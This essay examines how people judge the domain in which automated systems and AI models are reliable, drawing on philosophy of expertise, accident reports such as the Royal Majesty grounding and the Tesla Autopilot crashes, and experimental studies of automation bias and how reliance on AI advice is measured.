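A radiologist can defer to a program on ordinary scans only if she knows which scans are ordinary for that program. She can't learn this from its name, because a program sold for finding tumours on chest scans may fail on children, on images from a new scanner, or on a tumour next to a surgical scar.

### Methods and questions

Grundmann defines an expert as someone who judges more reliably than another person by using a particular method on relevant input. The definition refers to a particular method because an astronomer's skill at predicting a comet's return doesn't help her see it. The input matters as much as the method, since she can't predict the return without observations of the comet, however good her mathematics is.

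Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines a field as a set of questions, sometimes a very narrow one. On his account, an expert in the field has enough evidence to answer those questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence.

The two accounts usually agree for people, but Grundmann's is more useful for AI systems, because a system's reliability on a question can change while the question stays the same. After a hospital buys a new scanner, the question is still "Does this scan show a tumour?", but the program's method may work only on images from the old scanner.

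### Experts outside their fields

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested these claims and found them wrong, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne calls behavior like Pauling's epistemic trespassing, in which someone competent in one field passes judgment in a field where they lack competence.

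Pauling's case is easy to recognise, but Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers alone may lack evidence or skills from the other fields. Ballantyne argues that she should become less confident once she realises this, unless she has good reason to think that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, that her own evidence settles the matter, or that her skills transfer.

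He doubts that experts often have such a reason, and he cites psychological research on when skills transfer. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. The researchers had explained to some of them, chosen at random, how light bends at the surface and makes the target appear displaced. When the researchers changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

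The experiment also suggests why it is hard to know where a machine-learned skill stops working. A program trained on targets at one depth might learn a rule that works at every depth, or one that amounts to aiming a hand's width low. Both rules would score equally well in any test at the original depth.

Ballantyne mainly asks what trespassers should believe. Joshua DiPaolo, in "What's Wrong with Epistemic Trespassing?", treats trespassing as an abuse of authority over people who are vulnerable because they can't check what the expert tells them. This explains why few people worry about an engineer who lectures his family on politics. He has no expertise in politics, but he isn't using his standing as an engineer to make anyone believe him. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, describes the same danger. Audiences can't tell where a scientist's expertise ends, so they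 trust her to stay within it. One interviewee added that scientists who go beyond their expertise without saying so lose credibility on the subjects they do know.

Watson (2022) replies in *Epistemic neighbors* that experts often have good reason to cross the boundaries of their fields, because fields overlap or contain one another. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The haematologist in charge of the patient's care knows that a transplant requires good nutrition and that this patient can't absorb food properly. She can reject the recommendation without claiming to be an oncologist. A hospital lawyer may speak with authority on the legal definition of brain death, which she helps write into hospital policy, but not on how to set a ventilator.

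Watson still thinks some people trespass. Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent 1998 paper linked the MMR vaccine to autism, was a gastroenterologist who used his standing as a physician to speak as though he were an immunologist. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley also think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they have a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

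Watson supports his view with studies in which team-based medicine reduced errors by around 20%. These studies are good evidence for letting a nurse question a surgeon, but weaker evidence for trusting an expert who works outside their field alone, because a medical team usually includes someone who can correct the nurse.

Watson's argument also works less well for machines. A haematologist knows some oncology because medical schools teach both, so we can guess how much she knows about another field from how closely it is related to hers. We can't safely guess this way about a program. One that sorts photographs of moles may be useless on warts, which any dermatologist can recognise. A program also has no responsibility to its users, so it can't abuse its authority in DiPaolo's sense, but the people who sell it or decide where to use it do have that responsibility, and they can exploit its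 reputation much as Pauling exploited his own.

### Four boundaries

People describe the limits of an automated system in at least four ways, and the limits they describe need not coincide. Suppose a company sells a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious:

| Boundary | What it covers | The mole program |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | What the maker says the system is for | Any mole on any adult |
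| Validated population and task | The cases and the question on which someone has measured its accuracy | 2,000 patients at skin clinics, with moles sorted into harmless and suspicious |
| Operating conditions | The equipment and surroundings the makers designed it for | Photographs taken through a magnifying lens in good light |
| Training distribution | The kinds of examples it learned from, and how common each kind was | 100,000 images, nearly all of pale skin |

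Engineers who work on automated driving call the conditions a system is designed to operate in its operational design domain. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed.

A patient with dark skin falls within the mole program's intended use but largely outside its training distribution. The program may still be right about her moles, since programs can work on cases unlike those they learned from, but someone would have to test it to find out. A rare cancer with only twelve examples among the 100,000 training images is inside the training distribution, but the program may never have learned to recognise it.

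These boundaries are only evidence of the system's domain, which is where its methods are actually reliable. The validated population and task are usually the best evidence, because someone has checked the answers. But a validation result can mislead if it is an average. Suppose the program was right about 95% of the 2,000 patients, of whom 5% had dark skin. It could have been right about 97% of the patients with pale skin and only 57% of those with dark skin, because 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95.

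The stated intended use is the weakest evidence of the four, since a company can widen it by rewriting a sentence. The company can also narrow it with a disclaimer, such as one saying that the program does not give medical advice. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that an expert witness who says she isn't speaking as an expert on some point may still be trespassing. Similarly, if a company knows that people use its program to decide whether to see a doctor, a disclaimer won't make the program more reliable for that purpose.

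### Unfamiliar inputs

Overreach means that a system gives answers, or people let it make decisions, outside its domain with the authority it earned within that domain. One cause is input that differs from the training data. The difference can be obvious, as when someone gives the mole program a photograph of a carpet, or nearly invisible.

Suppose a hospital trains a program on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 1,000 show pneumonia. Staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and it prints a small label in the corner of each image. The label appears on 900 of the 1,000 images with pneumonia and on 900 of the 9,000 without. A program that ignored the lungs and called every labelled image pneumonia and every other image clear would classify 9,000 images correctly (900 with pneumonia and 8,100 without), or 90%.

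A second hospital, where pneumonia is equally common, buys the program. This hospital uses portable machines for everyone, so every image has the label. The program diagnoses pneumonia in every patient and is right about only 10% of them.

A real program would probably use the lungs as well as the label, so its accuracy would fall less. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found a version of this problem in programs trained to detect pneumonia. The programs could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and they often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't been trained on.

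In the invented case, no single image at the second hospital is unusual, since the program had already been given 900 labelled images of patients without pneumonia. The difference is how often the label and the disease occur together. Engineers have ways to detect unfamiliar inputs automatically, but checking one image at a time could easily miss this difference.

### A new task for an old tool

A system can also exceed its domain on familiar inputs if people use its answers for a new purpose. Suppose a program flags 90% of chest scans with a tumour and clears 90% of those without one. A hospital uses it on patients whose doctors already suspect cancer, and 30% of these patients have a tumour. Out of 1,000 of them, the program flags 270 who have a tumour and 70 who don't. A flag is right 79% of the time, so the hospital's doctors learn to take flags seriously.

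The hospital then decides to use the program to screen healthy people, of whom one in 200 has a tumour. Out of 10,000 people, the program flags 45 of the 50 who have a tumour and 995 of the 9,950 who don't. Now only about one flag in 23 is right. The program reads scans as well as before, but doctors who treat its flags the way they used to will frighten many healthy people and may send some for unnecessary biopsies.

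Whether to biopsy a healthy person is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. The answer depends on the scan, how common the disease is and how much harm a biopsy can do, but the program has information only about the scan. The same problem arises when an organisation lets a system that used to advise its staff make the decisions itself.

### A silent change of mode

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was 17 miles from that spot. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explained what had happened in its official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

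The ship's autopilot steered by a GPS receiver, which was accurate to within 100 metres when it had a satellite signal. Without a signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or currents that push the ship sideways, so its errors grow with time.

About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. Over the next 33 and a half hours, the wind and sea pushed the ship 17 nautical miles off course, a drift of about half a mile an hour, which was too slow for anyone to notice from the ship's motion.

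The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second chirp and the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what these meant, but all testified that they hadn't seen them. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software didn't check for the mark. The receiver could have triggered a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the autopilot's manufacturer, calls this a "silent" failure because the main console switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any visible change.

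The officers also relied on an alarm that was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. After the switch, the alarm was comparing two dead-reckoning estimates based on the same compass and speed readings. Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes, and these two were bound to make the same one, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted further off course.

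The ship carried Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, which gave the correct position when the ship ran aground. The NTSB concluded that regularly comparing its position with the GPS position should have revealed the error. Lookouts also reported red lights that ships in the correct lane don't normally see, and later blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer did nothing about these reports. He told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

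Grundmann's account fits this case well. The officers were still asking where the ship was and reading the answer from the same display, but the method behind it had changed from satellite positioning to dead reckoning. Dead reckoning works well for an hour or so in calm water. The officers mistakenly trusted its estimates as much as the satellite positions, which had proved reliable.

### Outside the operating conditions

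On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla hit a semitrailer whose driver had failed to give way, and the Tesla's driver was killed. He had turned on the speed control of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, 12.3 seconds before the crash and its steering 9.9 seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected no pressure on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds.

According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020), Autopilot wasn't designed for roads with cross traffic, but Tesla allowed drivers to use it there. Tesla told investigators that eight seconds without hands on the wheel was too short to trigger a warning. The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla contributed by failing to limit the system to the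 conditions it was designed for.

Tesla therefore knew of an operating boundary that the car did not enforce. It also had an earlier warning. A Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and the NTSB listed the operational design domain among the safety issues in that crash.

Keeping a system to suitable roads solves only part of the problem. In 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford cars using the company's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains that the driver of such a car remains responsible for detecting hazards. A driver who sees how well the car keeps to its lane may conclude that it will also stop for an obstacle, which is a different task. The NTSB (2026) recommended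 that federal guidelines address the known limitations of these systems, including how fast cars may go while using them.

Ford's spokesperson pointed out in a CNN story carried by KTVZ that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That finding is compatible with overreach, because a system can work exactly as its engineers intended and still be unreliable at something its user expects it to do.

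### Systems without a declared boundary

Tesla could have specified where Autopilot was meant to work and programmed it not to engage elsewhere. That is much harder for general-purpose language models. Their makers offer them for almost any task people can put into words, so the stated intended use excludes very little. The models' training data covers nearly every subject, but the models can still be unreliable on some of them.

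A model that can produce a plausible answer on any topic appears to have expertise that it may lack, which *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the "curse of competence". Lange makes the related point that a good record in many domains can make a system look infallible. A user who trusts the model on programming questions may then trust it on medical questions too, with no boundary between the two to make them reconsider.

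*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* recommends specialised models instead, arguing that users know what such a model is reliable about and can adjust their trust. This seems too optimistic. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver was extremely specialised, yet its users didn't notice for a day and a half that its positions had become unreliable. Users may know which subject a narrow system is for, but they also need to know which inputs and conditions it can handle.

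*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the uneven abilities of language models. It calls the boundary of a model's abilities jagged because a model can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally difficult. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

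About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks on average, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interviews with the company's staff. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and only 60% for those who had also received the introduction.

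This shows that skilled people can defer to a model on a problem beyond its abilities, even one that most of them could have solved alone. It doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary work, because the study deliberately used a task that GPT-4 would fail. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably solve the brand problem. A consultant who learned in 2023 which tasks to keep away from GPT-4 would now have an outdated list.

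*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggests that the length of a task is one guide to where models fail. The team timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. The best models of the time succeeded at almost all the tasks that took people less than four minutes, but at fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. Models also did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so the four-hour figure is out of date. Length is also only a rough guide, because a model may invent an answer to a question about an obscure court decision even if a lawyer could answer it in two minutes.

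*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that people should agree on competence thresholds for each domain before AI agents are widely used. Medical devices are validated for a particular population and task, and these thresholds would give general-purpose models something similar. But it is hard to decide how large a domain should be, because a model could pass a threshold for business advice as a whole and still fail every case where an interview contradicts the spreadsheet.

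Organisations can avoid some of this difficulty by testing a model on their own work. Suppose a law firm gives a model 200 questions about leases that its lawyers have already answered, and the model gets them all right. A model that was wrong 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test, so the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1.5%. If the firm asks 1,000 more, it should still be prepared for as many as 15 mistakes. The result applies only to that version of the model and to questions like the ones tested, so the firm would have to test the model again before relying on it for divorces.

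## Automation bias: when people follow a system without judging it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and neglect contrary information. Some of the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer on the brand problem may have shown this bias by never checking the interviews. Others may have read the interviews, seen nothing that seemed to contradict the model, and relied on it because it had worked well for them before. They would have submitted the same wrong recommendation, but not because of automation bias.

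Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The officers of the Royal Majesty made both. They first missed the loss of the satellite signal, and later kept to the displayed course despite the lookouts' reports.

Complacency is a closely related failing, in which someone responsible for watching a system checks it too rarely because they assume it is working. How often they should check depends on how much effort a check takes and what it can prevent. Suppose a program misses one tumour in every 500 scans, and a doctor needs two minutes to check a scan herself. If she checks them all and makes no mistakes, she will spend about 17 hours for each missed tumour she finds. A hospital might think that worthwhile, but nobody would spend that long looking for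 one misspelt name in an address list. For similar reasons, the psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers can't call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal operator would have checked.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour, not an attitude. Someone can distrust a system and still use its answer because she is short of time, or trust it and check the answer anyway. They also repeat an older distinction between misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. Disuse gets less attention, but it matters a great deal in one of the trials below.

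### The cockpit experiments

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, after studying how people use automated aids in aircraft cockpits. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events that showed up on its gauges. Some also had a computer that flagged the events and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

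In another simulator study, every professional pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such a warning, not shut it down.

The student experiment is good evidence of bias because the students had a more reliable source of information than the computer. The researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and that the computer was not always right.

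In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed complacency and both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. An operator usually has several tasks and can't give them all her full attention. A system that has worked well for a long time seems to need the least watching, so she turns to her other tasks. When nothing goes wrong, she takes this as a sign that the system needs little watching and checks it even less. If it then fails without raising an alarm, she misses the problem because she isn't looking at the gauge that would have shown it. If it raises a false alarm, she acts without checking the other gauges, or looks at them without noticing that their readings contradict the alarm.

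On this account, people should miss more failures when they are busy with other tasks, and experiments have found that they do. People also catch more failures when a system's reliability varies than when it stays constant, presumably because they keep watching a system that has recently been unreliable. Experience doesn't solve the problem, since a long run of good results leads people to stop looking.

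Divided attention is probably not the whole explanation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that researchers have also observed automation bias in people with only one task, and that the difficulty of checking a system's output may contribute. A doctor can give a slide her full attention and still be unable to tell that the program is wrong.

### Reasonable people follow errors too

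In the 90/70 example, a user who can't tell which disagreements she is right about does best by always following the system, even though she gives up seven right answers in 100 typical cases. An observer who counted only those seven cases might wrongly accuse her of automation bias.

An unbiased person can also go from a right answer to a wrong one when combining estimates. Suppose a pathologist, who diagnoses disease from tissue samples, thinks that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, while a program estimates 40%. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, she should average their estimates and answer 30%, because averaging cuts the typical error by about 30%. Now suppose the true figure is 22%, and the laboratory can run a certain genetic test only on samples with at least 25% tumour cells. She was right that the sample fell below the cutoff, and averaging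 put her final answer above it through bad luck rather than bias.

So a wrong answer that matches a system's wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias. We also need some reason to think the person neglected information she could have used. The students' gauges provide one. Another would be a change in how much people rely on a system when nothing relevant to its accuracy has changed.

### Two measures of reliance

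Researchers at least need to know what people would have answered without the system. Schemmer (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures with four co-authors. Someone answers a question, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as formulas, amount to this:

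- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of her own errors that she corrected after right advice, divided by the number of her errors that met with right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of her own right answers that she kept against wrong advice, divided by the number of her right answers that met with wrong advice.

Both leave out cases where the user and the system agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases don't clearly signal reliance. Someone who has already reached the same answer may have paid no attention to the system.

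The table applies the measures to the 90/70 example. In 100 cases, the user makes 27 errors that the system could correct and gives 7 right answers that the system could spoil. Five users have the same ability to answer alone but treat disagreements differently:

| What the user does when they disagree | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 27/27 (100%) | 0/7 (0%) | 90 |
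| Never follows it | 0/27 (0%) | 7/7 (100%) | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 80 |
| Judges fairly well | 19/27 (70%) | 5/7 (71%) | 87 |
| Judges very well | 24/27 (89%) | 5/7 (71%) | 92 |

For the first three users, the two percentages add up to 100%, as they do for anyone who follows the system equally often whether it is right or wrong. If such a user follows it in a share *p* of disagreements, her relative AI reliance is *p* and her relative self-reliance is 1 − *p*. A total above 100% therefore suggests that a user can to some extent tell good advice from bad.

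The user who judges fairly well would still get more answers right by always following the system. She keeps five right answers by rejecting wrong advice, but she also rejects eight pieces of right advice that would have corrected her mistakes. When she and the system disagree in this example, the advice is right 27 times and wrong 7 times, so raising AI reliance by one percentage point adds nearly four times as many right answers as raising self-reliance by one point.

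Low self-reliance therefore doesn't prove bias. A user who scores zero on self-reliance may be doing the best she can. She is biased if she had the information to judge very well but followed the system because she never looked at that information.

Measuring only how often people resist an AI system's wrong advice can make a change look better than it is, because the same change may also make them less likely to accept correct advice. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an experiment in which 126 people classified images with an AI system's help. Showing explanations alongside confidence scores increased relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) but reduced relative AI reliance (accepting correct advice).

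These measures require a question with a right answer, but a language model's reply can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. They also require the user to answer before seeing the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used this kind of procedure. Outside experiments, people often see the output first. Someone who has already answered has at least thought about the question, so these experiments may underestimate how readily people go along with a system in ordinary use.

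### Pathologists who changed their minds

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without help and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

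In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), someone whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of the cutoff followed the program to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues call this the rate of automation bias, and it falls within the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't change the rate, with 19 cases in each condition, but it seemed to make the errors larger. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it. With so few cases, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency, and the difference in error size could partly be due to chance.

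Some of the 38 cases were probably not bias. On average, participants gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own (0.44 and 0.55 in the researchers' statistical model), which would be sensible if the two were about equally accurate. Their average error fell when they had the program. People also give slightly different estimates when they look at the same image twice, and near the 25% line a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

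However, the program made substantial errors on about half of these images, though it did very well on the rest. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, but the experiment also used images from two other collections, one of them of bowel cancer. When participants crossed the line to agree with the program, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times. They relied on its estimates less when those were poor, but still used them. Their mistakes seem to have more to do with the program being used outside its domain than with people no longer thinking.

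A larger trial had very different results. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases with and without a program, at least four weeks apart. Half of the pathologists, chosen at random, began with the program. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the program to 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved.

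Only 32 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses (0.6%) were wrong where the same pathologist had been right without the program. In 20 of those 32, the program had displayed the right answer, so bad advice can't explain the errors. They are probably ordinary variation between two readings of the same slide. In the other 12 (0.2% of all assisted diagnoses), a pathologist gave up a right answer for the program's wrong one.

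These figures show little automation bias, but the program had few chances to mislead anyone because it was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. In 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's diagnosis matched the program's wrong one. Guo and colleagues think future interfaces should help pathologists judge when to trust the program. However, in 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without it.

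We can calculate both reliance measures from the published counts if we treat the diagnosis made without the program as the pathologist's first answer. The pathologists made 797 errors in cases where the program was right and corrected 473 of them with its help, a relative AI reliance of 59%. They had 34 right answers in cases where the program was wrong and kept 22 of them, a relative self-reliance of 65%. The two measures add up to well above 100%, which suggests that the pathologists had some ability to tell when the program was wrong. But 34 cases are very few, and a pathologist who reads a slide twice may change her answer for reasons unrelated to the program.

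The pathologists' main problem was that they relied on the program too little. They changed 12 right answers to wrong ones after bad advice, but kept 324 wrong answers when the program had given the right one. The program alone was right 97.7% of the time, so a pathologist who had simply copied its answers would have beaten the group's average by six percentage points. The pathologists could not have known this in advance, and a hospital with different patients or equipment could not count on the same result.

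Doctors may underuse language models in the same way. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.

### Extra effort and attitudes to AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, discusses automation bias. One of its main examples is an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people in the United States checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure labelled as the work of an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control which were wrong. They scored the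 last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the one on the screen. They rejected fewer figures than the others and accepted more wrong ones. This is the experiment's best evidence of bias, because having to type a correction doesn't affect whether the displayed figure is right.

The harm was small, though. The same participants were also less likely to reject correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Laziness may not fully explain why they rejected fewer figures, because someone who has to find the correct figure before rejecting the displayed one will sometimes discover that the displayed one was correct.

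Participants who thought well of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate than sceptics. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes a week earlier. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they did better. Suspicion was also an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Sceptics rejected more correct figures too, which might have lowered their overall accuracy if the system had been right 90% of the time.

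Participants missed many of the errors for reasons that had little to do with neglect. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. A participant who didn't understand the rules could check carefully and still miss the error. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these errors people would have made alone.

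The researchers found that offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't clearly improve accuracy. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no clear difference, although Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped how people used it later. Three tables may be too few to make anyone complacent or suspicious.

### Deliberately wrong advice

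Good systems rarely make errors on their own, so researchers who want to study errors often introduce them deliberately. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, who randomly gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations on written cases. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI and about 11 percentage points lower with the biased recommendations, and adding visual explanations didn't prevent the drop.

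Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial with a language model in 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, while the other half scored about 85%.

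This trial shows that training doesn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but it can't show how much harm the advice did, because the comparison group received good recommendations rather than none. Some of the 12-point gap may come from the misled physicians missing out on helpful advice instead of giving up right answers. The study by Jabbour and colleagues avoids this problem because it measured how clinicians did on their own.

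Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) think that some people who use AI stop judging its answers at all. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

The researchers tested 1,372 people in three experiments, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known such puzzle asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10, for a total of $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, but the researchers had secretly set it to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles.

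In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its right answers about 93% of the time and its wrong answers about 80% of the time, so they either could barely tell right answers from wrong ones or barely tried. The chatbot also made people more confident, even though half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, wrong answers still hurt performance when participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

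This is stronger evidence of neglect than the pathology studies provide. Checking a diagnosis takes years of training, but almost anyone can check that 10 cents and $1.10 don't add up to $1.10. Not checking may still have been reasonable for some participants, at least at first, because chatbots usually get such puzzles right and little depended on the answer. That excuse is much weaker for participants who kept following the chatbot after repeated feedback that it was wrong.

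### Why the rates differ so widely

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the researchers divide by. The lung pathology trial alone yields rates from 0.2% to 77.5%:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up for the program's wrong ones, out of all assisted diagnoses | 12/5,264 | 0.2% |
| All right answers lost, out of all assisted diagnoses | 32/5,264 | 0.6% |
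| Right answers given up for wrong ones, out of the cases where the program was wrong | 12/120 | 10% |
| Right answers given up for wrong ones, out of the cases where the program was wrong and the pathologist had been right | 12/34 | 35% |
| Diagnoses matching the program's wrong ones, out of the cases where the program was wrong | 93/120 | 77.5% |

A hospital needs the 0.2% to estimate how many patients the program's errors will harm, and a designer needs the 35% to judge how well pathologists resist those errors. The 35% is the opposite of the pathologists' relative self-reliance. The 77.5% is not useful for either purpose, because most of those pathologists had already been wrong. It resembles an older measure of overreliance that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, whatever the person thought beforehand. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it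 in ten of their 22 experiments.

The rate for all cases is the product of three others:

rate = (how often the system is wrong) × (how often the user is right in those cases) × (how often she then gives up her right answer)

For the lung pathologists, this rate is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 0.2%. For the user in the 90/70 example who always follows the system, it is 10% × 70% × 100%, or 7%. She is doing the best she can, yet her rate is about 30 times that of the lung pathologists and the same as the rate Rosbach and colleagues report as automation bias. Such a rate can't show on its own whether people are biased, because it depends at least as much on the system's accuracy as on its users.

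Working alone, the lung pathologists were right in 83% of all cases but in only 28% of those where the program was wrong, so they and the program tended to fail on the same slides. In a sense, this protected them from automation bias, because they had fewer right answers to give up when the program was wrong. It also makes a pathologist a weaker safeguard against the program's errors than her overall accuracy suggests.

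People's ability to check an answer also varies. The students in the cockpit experiment could use gauges they knew were right, and the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments needed only simple arithmetic. Pathologists have no such decisive check while they look at a slide, but experience seems to help, since people with more years in the field relied on the program less in the tumour-cell study. We can learn little about such experts from most research, because 20 of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without special knowledge of the task.

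Researchers who plant only a few errors learn very little, as in the lung trial, which had 34 informative cases. Planting many makes the system far worse than any a hospital would knowingly buy. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people watch a system more closely when it often fails, so experiments with many errors may make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. Low stakes could have the opposite effect, because someone solving puzzles online has less reason to check an answer than a doctor with a patient. A hospital could get a more realistic figure by slipping an occasional wrong result into practice cases over several months and recording what its doctors looked at before they accepted it.

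## How a user can recognise that a system has exceeded its domain

The people who most need an authority are often the least able to notice when it fails. A pathologist can sometimes see that a program has misread a slide, but a patient who asks a chatbot about the same slide usually can't, because he lacks the knowledge he is asking for. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds this problem in Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind.

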